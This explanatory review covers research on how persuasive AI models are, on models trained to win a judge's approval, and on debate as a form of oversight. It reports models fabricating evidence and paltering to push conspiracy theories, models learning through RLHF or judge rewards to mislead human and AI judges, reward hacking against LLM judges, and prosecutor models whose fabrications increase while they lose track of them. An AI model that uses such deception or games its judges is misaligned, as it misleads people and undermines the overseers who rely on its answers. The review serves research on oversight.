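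In these experiments, freedom to lie helped the AI a lot when it argued for false beliefs, but had no measurable benefit when it argued for true ones. An advantage for truth appeared when the AI had to stick to accurate claims on both sides. Among comparable conversations in which the model was willing to argue either way, debunking then moved people about three points further than bunking. The confidence interval runs from 0.1 to 6.1 points, so the advantage may be tiny, and the researchers did not preregister this experiment. Still, the result suggests that there are better arguments for true beliefs than for false ones, and that a liar can make up the difference by inventing arguments.

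The rule did not stop the model from misleading people. When it argued for a conspiracy theory under the rule, only 5.9% of its relevant claims were clearly false, but belief in the theory still rose. Costello and colleagues call this *paltering*, using true statements to create a false impression. The model also did this without the rule. In the quarter of bunking conversations with the most accurate claims, belief rose by 10.7 points in the first experiment and 11.5 in the second.

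The fourth experiment used newer models with their normal safeguards and permission to invent evidence. Three of them mostly did what they were told:

| Model | Change in belief when arguing for the theory | Change when arguing against it | Share of its claims for the theory that were false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 41% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 82% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 89% |

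Claude made the fewest false claims of the three models and raised belief the most, while Gemini made the most false claims and raised belief the least. Three models are too few to establish a pattern, but false claims don't seem to account for most of the persuasion. Which side had the advantage also varied between models, so the advantage may depend more on how well a particular model argues each side than on which side is true.

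The fourth model, GPT-5.2, complied with instructions to argue for the theory only 21% of the time. It argued against the theory in most of the other conversations, and belief fell by 14.0 points among people it was supposed to convince. A developer can therefore give true claims an advantage that doesn't depend on the listener's judgment. This protects people only as long as the model keeps refusing to argue for false claims, and training that rewarded it purely for convincing people would not encourage it to refuse.

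### What people would say in public

Participants in the fourth experiment also wrote a social media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and rated how likely they would be to share it. After debunking, the proportion who would publish a post supporting the theory fell by 23.9 percentage points, and the proportion who would publish one against it rose by 22.2. After bunking by Claude or Grok, the proportion who would publish a supporting post rose by less than nine points, which was not clearly different from no change. In conversations where the model followed its instructions, debunking shifted the posts about three times as far as bunking did.

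The difference was just as large among people whose private belief had not moved towards the AI's position. Costello and colleagues think that people are more careful about what they post because sharing something false can damage their reputation. If so, people may be easier to fool into believing something false than into saying it under their own name. A judge who has to defend a verdict to other people might then accept fewer falsehoods than one who decides anonymously. The experiment didn't test that, and the posts were hypothetical because the researchers did not want to put more conspiracy theories online.

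### Quizzes with a right answer

A quiz makes it easier to tell which side is right. Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, recruited 1,242 people for a quiz of ten questions, each with two possible answers. Some took it alone. Others chatted during the quiz with a persuader, either another participant or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, who was secretly instructed on each question to push them towards the right answer or the wrong one. Quiz takers earned money for correct answers, and human persuaders earned money when quiz takers chose the answer they were pushing. The quiz takers knew that the advice might not be helpful.

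| | Correct answers | Odds of a correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 70.2% | 2.4 to 1 |
| Claude argues for the right answer | 82.4% | 4.7 to 1 |
| Claude argues for the wrong answer | 55.1% | 1.2 to 1 |
| A person argues for the right answer | 78.0% | 3.5 to 1 |
| A person argues for the wrong answer | 62.4% | 1.7 to 1 |

Claude lowered accuracy by 15.1 points when it was deceptive and raised it by 12.2 points when it was truthful. But Liu and colleagues point out that people who already get 70% right can gain at most 30 points and can lose up to 70. Odds give a fairer comparison. Claude roughly doubled the odds of a correct answer when it told the truth and roughly halved them when it lied, so once again neither honesty nor deception had much of an advantage.

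In a second study with another model, DeepSeek v3, deceptive advice had a larger effect than truthful advice. People working alone got 75.3% right. Truthful advice raised this to 83.6%, increasing the odds of a correct answer by a factor of 1.7, while deceptive advice lowered it to 57.8%, reducing the odds by a factor of 2.2.

As the quiz went on, the share of people who followed Claude when it argued for a wrong answer fell by about 1.6 percentage points with each question, while there was no clear decline when it argued for the right one. Some quiz takers stayed at least 80% confident in the correct answer while Claude argued against it. After such an experience, people followed Claude's advice 60.5% of the time, compared with 72.6% otherwise. The same experience with a human persuader made almost no difference, which suggests that the gap wasn't simply due to these people being more stubborn.

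Lying therefore hurts a persuader if the judge catches the lie and the two meet again, but not otherwise.

### Persuasion by quantity

If true and false arguments persuade about equally well, something other than their truth must make them persuasive. The best candidate is the factual claims they contain, accurate or not. *Just the Facts* (2026) varied how an AI system argued against conspiracy theories. The system was much less persuasive when it had to avoid evidence and reasoned counterarguments. When it only provided relevant facts and counterarguments, without being told to persuade anyone, belief in the theories still fell by 11.6 points.

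To find out what makes a model more persuasive, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 19 models argue for positions on 707 political issues with 76,977 adults in the UK. They used an AI fact-checker to rate the accuracy of 466,769 of the models' claims. The most effective instruction was to provide facts and evidence, which moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when models were told only to be as persuasive as possible. Telling stories or appealing to the listener's moral values worked less well, and tailoring arguments to the individual added less than half a point on average.

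The more persuasive settings also tended to produce less accurate claims. When instructed to provide facts, a March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, and the fact-checker rated 62% of them accurate. With other instructions it made fewer than ten, of which 78% were rated accurate. Presumably the model ran out of good evidence but kept making claims.

The researchers also optimized some models to persuade their human judges. They trained a reward model on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how much a reply would change a person's mind. At each turn, the persuader wrote at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This made the open-source models 2.3 points more persuasive and cut the share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points.

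The false claims seem to have been a by-product of making more claims, rather than a source of persuasion. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to use fabricated information, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. This is a weak test, because the share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points. Across all the experimental conditions, though, inaccurate claims did not add to persuasion once the researchers controlled for the total number of claims. Listeners did not penalize inaccurate claims either, so selection for persuasion would not have removed them.

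Political questions usually have no correct answer, so the study can show whether people punish false claims but not whether they resist false conclusions. The same limitation applies to *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a later series of experiments that compared AI systems with the best human persuaders. These included 56 elite competitive debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the policy issues, prepared for about eight hours each and competed for bonuses of up to £1,000. The debaters moved the people they talked to by 8.3 points, and the AI systems moved people by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. The AI systems also beat ordinary people, the winners of an online persuasion tournament and professional fundraisers.

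The debaters then spent two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool. They could practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their own past conversations. Afterwards they made 54% more checkable claims but became only one point more persuasive, a gain that could be due to chance.

Limiting the AI worked better than training the people. The debaters wrote about 54 words per reply and took 95 seconds over each, while the AI wrote 294 words in less than a second. When the researchers limited the AI to replies of about the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Its checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to about 12.

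Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of checkable claims explained 89% of the variation in how persuasive the groups were, while the number of accurate claims explained 75%. These comparisons between groups do not prove that the claims caused the persuasion, and the limit on the AI changed its speed and length as well as its claims. In *Just the Facts*, instructions to be concise cut the number of claims from 26 to 18 without detectably reducing persuasiveness. Perhaps the first dozen or so claims matter much more than the later ones.

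Listeners were bad at noticing false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with whether listeners felt that their partner had lied or made things up. They could hardly have checked every claim during the conversation. If checking a claim takes two minutes, checking 37 takes 74 minutes, and the typical conversation lasted 14. Brandolini's remark about refuting bullshit fits these conversations well, since there was no opponent to check claims for the listeners.

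### How far the laboratory results reach

Most of these experiments measure what paid volunteers report a few minutes after a conversation. People might say they agree out of politeness or because they have guessed what the researchers want. Hackenburg and colleagues checked this by contacting people again, typically ten months later. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. The AI's remaining effect is hard to explain as politeness. In the 2025 study, between 36% and 42% of the effect remained after one month.

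Some evidence is about actions too. In the last of the 2026 experiments, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. A conversation with Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average gift by 21 pence, and one with a professional fundraiser raised it by 7 pence. When the researchers offered a new bonus about four and a half months later, neither effect was detectable. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), by several of the same researchers, also found sizeable effects on political behaviour.

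A more serious limit for comparing true and false answers is that the true ones were mostly public knowledge. The models had presumably learned many refutations of well-known conspiracy theories, and some participants must have come across them too. When a model presents its own new proof or program, the judge may have no such background. The judge would then be less likely to reject a false answer, but might also be easier to convince of a true one than the participants were here, because the judge would not have already heard it and found it unconvincing.

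Outside the laboratory, people can also decline to listen. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave 3,160 people a chatbot to use for eight weeks. In one group, the chatbot covertly argued against each person's view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. Another group used an unmodified chatbot and then had a single conversation in which an AI openly tried to persuade them. The covert persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, and the open conversation moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much. These shifts correspond to 1 and 21 percentage points on a yes-or-no question about the policy.

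The covert chatbot could argue only when the user raised the subject. People rarely ask a chatbot about economic policy while getting help with an email, so many users may have seen very little of its argument. The result is therefore better evidence of how seldom an AI system gets the chance to persuade than of how well it persuades when it gets that chance. The researchers conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot cannot force anyone into an open argument.

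One of them, Joshua Kalla, had also helped produce some of the laboratory evidence. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) ran two survey experiments with 19,145 people and found that leading models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. Both findings can be true if people in surveys pay attention to arguments that they would ignore elsewhere.

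The economist Karthik Tadepalli (2026) goes further in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, arguing that success in studies does not translate into persuasion in the real world. He reasons that every political campaign and intelligence agency can use these models, so if they worked as well as the studies suggest, we should be able to see the results. In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, written for the research group Forethought, Linch (2026) reaches a similar but more tentative conclusion and warns that it is surprisingly hard to know how persuasive current systems are.

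The absence of visible effects is only moderate evidence that AI persuasion is weak. In late October 2026, CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* described American campaigns as still experimenting with AI text messages and only sometimes using them to persuade. If two rival campaigns both use persuasive models, their effects may also largely cancel out, leaving a normal-looking election result. A successful covert operation would go unreported. But the longer such tools are cheap and widely available without any visible effect, the less plausible these explanations become.

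This dispute is mostly about whether people will give an AI system their attention. A judge, such as a person paid to rate a model's answers or to decide whether its code is safe to use, has to read the argument. In that respect the judge is more like someone in the single open conversation than someone in the eight weeks of covert persuasion. A careful judge also looks for mistakes, which most of these participants had little reason to do. The quiz takers did have a reason, because they stood to lose money by believing a lie, but Claude still misled many of them.

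## What models learn when a judge's approval is the reward

In most of those experiments, researchers told the AI system which side to argue. Developers who train a model on a judge's approval don't ask it to defend false answers, but it may learn to do so.

In 2024, Wen and colleagues tested this with people as the final judges. They trained two small models, both long out of date, to answer questions about long passages and to write programs. For each reading question, the model chose between two answers and argued for its choice. Each programming problem had 34 tests on average, and a program counted as correct if it passed all of them.

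People could not score every attempt during training, so the researchers used substitutes. In one reading experiment, the reward model was trained to imitate people's verdicts on similar arguments. In another, it was trained on votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where users pick the better of two models' replies. In the programming experiment, a program earned the reward if it passed the two easiest tests for its problem, because people in the pilot had relied on a few simple tests. Afterwards, 35 experienced readers and 10 students who could program judged answers from before and after training, without knowing which were which.

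| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval | False-positive rate before | False-positive rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, verdicts on similar arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three experiments. The false-positive rates cover only questions the model got wrong both before and after training, so their rise after training isn't due to a difference in the questions.

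Before training, the reading model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other. Afterwards its arguments were more consistent, and its invented evidence was more convincing. On a question about redirecting money to open-access journals, it backed the wrong answer with made-up statistics about the economic benefits, and a reader commented that the statistics showed the answer was correct. Incorrect programs written before training usually failed the first test a judge wrote, while later ones could pass all three to five of the judge's tests. The later programs were also harder to read, so judges had to rely more on testing.

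In December 2025, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argued in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that major bugs made the training behind these results unrealistic and very prone to reward hacking. When they corrected one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claims. They admitted in a forum post about the critique that their evidence is not comprehensive.

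In the programming experiment, a program that handled only easy cases received the same reward as a correct one, so the model had no incentive to get the hard cases right. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness instead, the model's answers became more accurate and misled people far less often. The experiment is therefore better evidence of what a very weak reward can do than of what ordinary training does.

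### More convincing answers that are no more correct

Later experiments have mostly used AI judges, which makes it easy to compare the judge's verdicts with an answer key withheld from the judge. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) had a small Qwen model solve grade-school mathematics problems and then judge its own solutions. Training made the model more likely to produce the solutions it had accepted and less likely to produce those it had rejected. Zhou switched off the model's usual step-by-step thinking, so it got only 21% of the answers right before training.

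After two rounds of training, the judge's approval had risen from 72% to 94%, but accuracy was still about 20%. The wrong answers that the judge accepted were short, tidy solutions with arithmetic errors, unlike the empty replies that Lyu and colleagues planted. In a control experiment, Zhou rewarded answers that matched the key instead. Accuracy rose by three percentage points and the judge's approval did not inflate, so rewarding the judge's verdicts had caused the inflation.

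The trained model's mistakes also fooled judges that had played no part in its training. In one of the three training runs, the judges accepted these shares of its wrong answers:

| Judge | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| The model itself (Qwen3-4B) | 65% | 91% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 92% |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% |
| Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma unanimously | 44% | 55% |

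Requiring unanimous approval from three judges helped, but not enough. Training with their unanimous approval as the reward raised the share of wrong answers that all three accepted from 41% to 73%. The share accepted by the larger Qwen judge, which had no role in that training, rose from 56% to 85%.

Judges that reason before giving a score don't necessarily solve this either. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) found that every model they trained against judges that didn't reason learned to reward hack. Models trained against the best reasoning judges also scored well with a stronger judge, but they found that one of these models had learned a formula that earned high scores without doing what the user asked.

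How far approval can exceed accuracy depends on how often the generator is wrong. If a is its accuracy, then

approval − accuracy = (1 − a) × false-positive rate − a × false-negative rate.

The difference cannot exceed 1 − a, the share of answers that are wrong. At 20% accuracy, it could reach 80 points, and Zhou measured about 74. When the same model could think before answering, it started at 84% accuracy, and the difference after training was only about nine points. That nine-point difference may understate the problem for a model that developers use mainly on questions that are hard for it.

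Selecting answers with a judge has a similar effect to training. Zhou had a model write 16 programs for each problem and kept the one that its own judge preferred. The judge's approval exceeded the true pass rate by 20 points with one program and by 59 points with 16, but the share of chosen programs that passed the real tests rose only from 27% to 29%.

When Zhou repeated the mathematics experiment with a Gemma model, approval became inflated in only three of five training runs.

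### A judge that answers first

In Zhou's mathematics experiment, a judge told to work out the problem independently and reject doubtful answers still accepted 72% of the wrong ones. When it had to write down its own answer before comparing it with the submitted one, it accepted only 1.2%. The judge could solve 93% of these problems by itself, but the answer in front of it seems to have influenced its checking, as with the graders who showed answer confirmation bias.

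A judge that commits to its own answer accepts a wrong one only if it makes the same mistake. Zhou also based the reward on a judge that solved the problems without seeing the generator's answers. In those runs, the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers, though accuracy stayed about the same.

But having the judge answer first works only if it can solve the problem. In the letter problem, a judge that takes the same shortcut as the generator will also get 128 and accept the generator's answer. In the programming experiment, answering first helped every judge except the smallest, which got slightly worse because most of its own solutions were wrong. The method also needs answers that are easy to compare, which rules out essays and most research.

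*A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) tested ten judges that can interpret images and found a much smaller benefit from having them answer first. This increased their rejection of wrong answers by 13%, while telling them to be conservative increased it by 25%.

### Prosecutors at the Old Bailey

In Zhou's experiment, a model could also win approval by answering correctly. Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), at Microsoft Research and Princeton, rewarded persuasion more directly in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*. A model's reward grew the further it moved a judge towards a fixed conclusion. The researchers used 1,221 criminal trials held between 1674 and 1913 at the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court, training models on 1,121 of them and keeping the other 100 for testing.

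The model plays the prosecutor and receives a list of the evidence. A second model plays a juror, who cannot see the list. The prosecutor addresses the juror three times, and after each speech the juror gives a probability of conviction. The reward is the final probability minus the starting one, plus a small bonus for using the right format. If the juror moves from 10% to 70%, the reward is 0.6 before the bonus. The prosecutor has instructions to be honest about what it presents, but the reward doesn't depend on its honesty. There is no defence lawyer.

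One trial concerned Francis Smith, accused of murdering Thomas Millwood in January 1804. The evidence included rumours of a ghost in Hammersmith and a relative's warning to Millwood that his white clothes could cause trouble. The model's output included an unsupported claim that nobody had reported seeing a phantom on the night of the killing. A juror who has only the prosecutor's account cannot tell that this claim is invented.

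A sceptical juror started with a 10% probability of conviction. Before training, the two main models raised this by 49 and 37 percentage points. After 100 training steps, both raised it by 86 points, to about 96%. Fabricated claims rose from about one per trial to more than six. The trained prosecutors also misrepresented real evidence more often and put more pressure on the juror, for example by urging it to update its belief.

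The smaller model used false information in nearly every trial after training with the sceptical juror, compared with 73% of trials after training with a juror who started at 50%. Fabrication also increased in two roles the models had not trained on, a nutritionist advising a patient and a seller trying to get a buyer to view a house.

The same model served as the juror and as the auditor that identified the fabrications. The auditor could compare the speeches with the evidence, so the juror probably lacked information more than ability. The juror was more like Madoff's investors reading their statements than a judge who sees every line of a proof and still misses the mistake.

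Honest methods were also associated with persuasion. Wei and colleagues classified the strategies in 8,800 simulated trials, using a list of 31 acceptable and 11 unacceptable ones. After adjusting for differences between cases, models and instructions, they found that logical appeals and anchoring were among the strategies most strongly associated with a larger change of belief, along with fabrication, misrepresentation and telling the juror what to believe. Anchoring means giving the juror an early piece of information as a reference point. These are only correlations, and a speech can use several strategies at once.

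A false claim and a sound argument received the same reward if they changed the juror's view equally, so training could reinforce whichever the model found more easily. If the real evidence is weak, inventing a fact is presumably easier than finding a good argument.

### Whether the model knew it was making things up

A model acting as prosecutor might know that the evidence doesn't support a fact it invents, or it might not notice. To find out which, Wei and colleagues collected fabricated claims from the start, middle and end of training and asked the models whether each claim was true. In one version, the model saw only the case, the evidence and the claim. In the other, it played the prosecutor again, saw the conversation up to just before the fabrication, and had to answer truthfully for the court record.

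If a model rejects a claim it earlier presented as fact, that looks like deception, but if it accepts the claim, it may have believed its own invention. The researchers found cases of both. As training went on, the models' fabrications became easier to recognise, but the models became worse at recognising them. The models also made more mistakes when they were back in the role of prosecutor.

The second version is harder to interpret, because a model playing a prosecutor might be keeping up a lie when it insists that the claim is true. But the trained models also did worse on the simpler question, which gives them less reason to lie. This suggests that training on persuasion can weaken a model's ability to recognise its own fabrications, which would make lying take less effort.

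Wei and colleagues gave the models extra training on telling real evidence from invented evidence. The models became almost perfect at this, but used unacceptable strategies about as often as before.

Telling the models which strategies were unacceptable made them use those strategies less at first, and training them on honest speeches reduced the use further. Much of this improvement disappeared once the models began earning rewards for persuasion. Some models noted in their reasoning that a strategy was forbidden and then used it.

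Changing the reward worked better. The researchers subtracted 0.3 for each type of unacceptable strategy that the auditor found in a trial, so using one increased the reward only if it raised the juror's probability by more than 30 percentage points. After 200 steps, the models used 55% to 57% fewer of these strategies. Starting with honest speeches written by a stronger model increased the reduction to between 61% and 72%. The models still became more persuasive, but less so than without the penalty.

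Most of the reduction came from putting less pressure on the juror, while fabrication and other distortions were harder to remove. The penalty also depends on an auditor who can see the evidence. Where nobody can check a claim, penalizing detected fabrication could teach a model to fabricate in ways that are harder to detect.

### Why some flawed rewards do little harm

Judges make mistakes in nearly all training of this kind, and models often improve anyway. In *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026) trained small Qwen models on medical, legal and financial questions, with a judge checking each answer against a list of criteria. They compared up to 12 judges and had three leading models grade the results.

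One of the cheaper judges, Gemma 4 26B, cost about 45 cents per 1,000 medical answers, compared with $133 for Claude Opus 4.6. Models trained with Gemma scored on average only one point below those trained with the best judge tested, and achieved 95% of the available improvement. The researchers did not train any models with the most expensive judges, which might have done better.

Very weak judges did do harm. The smallest Qwen model ended well below its starting score after training with one of them. But judges that seemed about equally accurate also led to different results. On difficult medical questions, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen3 8B agreed with the leading models about equally well (0.76 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement). Training with Gemma as the judge gave some of the best results, while Qwen3 8B ended below its starting score when it judged its own answers. The cause of this difference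 is unknown.

Part of the difference between harmless and harmful errors is whether the generator can learn to cause them. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* works this out for training that compares several answers to the same problem. Suppose A is the push that correct verdicts would give towards an answer, and with probability p all the verdicts in the group are reversed. The average push is then

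(1 − p) × A + p × (−A) = (1 − 2p) × A.

If p is 20%, the average push is still in the right direction but only 60% as strong, and at 50% it disappears. The generator can't exploit these errors because they don't depend on what it writes. It can, however, repeat whatever fooled the judge, such as an impressive statistic or one of the planted replies.

The same study also replaced program tests with judges, which were models that predicted whether a program would pass. With a small judge, the generator's score on the real tests rose from about 0.49 to 0.70 and then fell to 0.65, while the judge's rewards kept rising. With a larger judge, the generator finished at 0.87, close to the 0.88 reached by training with the real tests. There was only one run with each judge.

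Plesner and colleagues did not specifically test whether generators could exploit their cheap judges. They also gave the judges criteria describing part of what a good answer should contain, which Zhou's judge had to work out for itself. Their results therefore show that a cheap judge can be good enough when it has such criteria and training is fairly short, but longer training could still expose its weaknesses.

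A judge's accuracy can also fall during training even if the judge doesn't change. In the training that produced the 128 solution, Kenton and colleagues found that the judge's verdicts became less accurate as the generator learned which wrong answers the judge would accept. When they trained the generator alongside a critic, the judge's performance stayed stable.

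## Experiments in which an opponent answers the convincing falsehood

In most training of this kind, no opponent contradicts the generator, but Kenton and colleagues' experiment included a critic that did. It followed several years of work comparing debate with consultancy, most of it without training.

### Quotations the judge can trust

In the earliest tests, people debated questions about long passages for one or two turns, which did not significantly improve the judges' accuracy. Debate did better in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*. The FAR.AI talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* explains that study's design. The debaters have read a story of 5,000 to 8,000 words that the judge has not, and they can show the judge quotes certified to appear in it. In the consultancy version, a single speaker argues for the right answer half the time and the wrong answer half the time.

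Debate beat consultancy when the debaters were people, but not when they were GPT-4. A few months later, Khan, Hughes and colleagues found that debate also beat consultancy with language models as debaters, and their human judges answered up to 88% of the questions correctly. Judges were more accurate when the debaters were more persuasive, but stronger consultants made them less accurate because the judges agreed with them more often, whether or not they were right.

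A certified quote works like the pixel in the cat-and-dog game. A liar can pick an unrepresentative quote but cannot forge one, and the opponent can reply with a better one. If the question is who stole the necklace and the story ends with the butler's confession, quoting the confession settles it. The judge learns a missing fact and doesn't have to find a mistake in an argument. In the letter problem, however, the judge has already seen everything, so the opponent has nothing new to quote.

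Results with hidden texts may therefore show that debaters are good at finding evidence rather than that judges are good at recognizing false arguments. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* supports this reading. When the judge had the same information as the debaters, debate's advantage over consultancy shrank, and debate did not consistently beat a judge who answered the question alone.

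### People who already have an opinion

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 34 people with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 sceptics to judge factual claims about the disease, such as whether homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical ones. GPT-4o argued either one side (consultancy) or both sides (debate) over three rounds, and the judges could ask questions. Debate raised the judges' accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while consultancy left it almost unchanged. Final accuracy was 15.2 points higher with debate than with consultancy among people with mainstream views, but only 4.7 points higher among sceptics, a difference that could be due to chance.

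The average for consultancy hides two large effects, which appear when one separates the sessions by what the consultant was arguing for:

| | Sessions | Judges right before | Judges right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultant argues for the right answer | 218 | 62% | 84% |
| Consultant argues for the wrong answer | 230 | 61% | 37% |
| Debate | 448 | 63% | 70% |

A truthful consultant multiplied the odds of a correct judgment by about 3.2, and an untruthful one divided them by about 2.6. As in the persuasion experiments, truth had at most a small advantage. If these two effects offset each other in a debate, it would multiply the odds by about 1.2 (3.2 ÷ 2.6), but the actual figure was 1.4. On this rough calculation, debate helped mainly because the judge no longer heard only the liar. GPT-4o also had reference documents to cite, so some of the benefit may again have come from evidence that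 the judges lacked. The researchers also tested climate claims, but only with AI judges.

Carro and colleagues used stronger debaters in their October 2026 study of 507 people. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued about little-known developments in science and technology, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). Each participant chose between a true and a false statement, read a debate with three short speeches per side, and chose again.

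Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% in the main debate group but showed no clear change in the consultancy group, where it went from 51.3% to 48.8%. The debate group had more room to improve because it started below the 50% expected from guessing. With about 90 people, its final score is also hard to distinguish from guessing. But accuracy also rose in two other groups that read debates before discussing them, from 52.0% to 63.0% and from 50.5% to 54.3%. Average accuracy across the three debate groups rose from about 48% to 58%. Debate therefore probably helped, but these judges still chose the false statement about four times out of ten.

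The judges' confidence helped predict whether they were right. Those who rated it at 85 or more out of 100 after a debate were right 75% of the time, though only about 28% of judges were that confident. Developers could use only the confident verdicts as rewards, but they would have to discard most verdicts.

### A consultant who is usually right

Consultants in these experiments argued for a wrong answer half the time, which makes them easy to beat. Open consultancy, in which the consultant chooses its own answer, is a harder test. If the consultant is right 75% of the time, a judge who always believes it will also be right 75% of the time.

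Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, found this hard to improve on. They gave 192 people four questions each, on medicine, two areas of law and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. The participants knew that the model was usually but not always right. It had answered exactly three of each person's four questions correctly. Participants could question a chatbot for as long as they liked, and half of them first read arguments for both answers.

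Participants' scores rose from about 56% to 71%, still below the model's 75%. Those who had read both arguments scored 73% and the others 69%, a difference that could be due to chance. Reading both arguments made people less willing to follow the model, and they did better on the questions the model had got wrong. In a second experiment, people who researched the model's answers online became more confident in them, even when the answers were wrong.

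These models are long out of date, but the comparison still matters, though it is a little unfair to debate. If a judge always believes the model, the judge will be right 75% of the time but will accept every wrong answer, a false-positive rate of 100%, so the judge's approval provides no training signal. A judge who catches some wrong answers can be more useful even if their overall accuracy is no higher.

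### Rhetoric that works for either side

In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu and colleagues asked debaters to exploit their judges' weaknesses, which nobody had done in the experiments above. Their AI debaters argued over who was guilty in four detective stories with known culprits, and neither side could invent facts. In most debates, the researchers rewrote one side's speeches using a technique such as extra length, technical jargon or a logical fallacy. They did this equally often for the side accusing the real culprit and the side accusing an innocent suspect.

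The resulting shift of 8.6 percentage points towards the rewritten side could therefore help an honest debater as much as a liar. The four techniques had similar estimated effects, between 7.1 and 11.1 points, but too few people saw each one to be sure that any works by itself. If both debaters used them, the effects might largely cancel. But a debater that didn't would be at a disadvantage, so training would probably teach honest debaters to manipulate the judge too.

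The judges in this study also did little better than guessing overall. They identified the culprit 63% of the time when the honest side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. The effect of speaking order may partly be an accident, because there were only four stories and each had a fixed order. The researchers also made the task deliberately hard by choosing the innocent suspect whom readers of the story most often thought guilty.

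People who correctly named the side that used biased rhetoric had voted for that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. Noticing the rhetoric may have protected them, but the researchers asked about it only after the verdict, and someone who has just voted against a debater may be quicker to call that debater biased.

### Several judges instead of one

If judges have different weaknesses, a jury might correct for them. Carro and colleagues combined the votes of people who had read debates. Individual judges were right 61.3% of the time. Majority voting raised this only to 62.5%, and weighting votes by confidence raised it to 65.3%. Letting people discuss the debate did not help.

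The researchers also built panels of AI judges. Their instructions gave some judges a true general belief about the topic and others a false one. The judges read a debate, formed an opinion and then discussed it with the rest of the panel. Judges in the minority often gave in, but how often depended on whether they were right and on who else was on the panel:

| Panel | Minority judge switches from right to wrong | Minority judge switches from wrong to right |
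|---|---|---|
| Three copies of one model | 25.8% | 17.7% |
| Seven copies of one model | 16.5% | 8.6% |
| Three varied judges | 18.7% | 25.8% |
| Seven varied judges | 11.1% | 27.8% |

In the uniform panels, wrong positions seem to have been more persuasive than right ones, even though the judges who gave up a right answer had started more confident. In the varied panels, right positions seem to have been more persuasive. Discussion raised the accuracy of the varied panels of seven from 58.3% to 64.3%. Larger panels were no more accurate than smaller ones.

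This is weak evidence that falsehood has an advantage. Carro and colleagues point out that the judges with false beliefs may simply have followed their instructions more firmly. A model told to defend a falsehood is also a poor substitute for a judge that a generator has fooled. The members of the varied panels were often different models and also had different invented personal backgrounds, so it is unclear which difference helped.

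### When an AI judge can use a critic

Debate helped single AI judges less reliably than it helped people. Without any instructions about what to believe, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4% after reading the debates. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance, and the much smaller Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. The leading models probably knew many of the facts already, so they had little to gain.

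In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky and colleagues looked for what separates the successes from the failures. A generator solved programming problems or visual logic puzzles, and a critic from the same model then agreed or disagreed with the solution. The judge could see the whole problem and solution. The researchers compared this setup with open consultancy, using a score that weights right and wrong answers equally. They also reviewed samples of the judges' correct verdicts to see how often the judge had checked the work itself.

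| Generator and critic | Judge | Gain from adding a critic | Judge checked the work, without a critic | Judge checked the work, with a critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.7 points | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 7.3 to 14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

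The critic helped when it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and when the judge treated its objections as claims to check. For example, the critic can give an input on which a program fails, and the judge can then trace what the program does with that input. In the three successful pairings, the critic cut the false-positive rate by 7 to 10 points, while the judge rejected about as many right answers as before. In the last two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge often just summarised what the critic had written.

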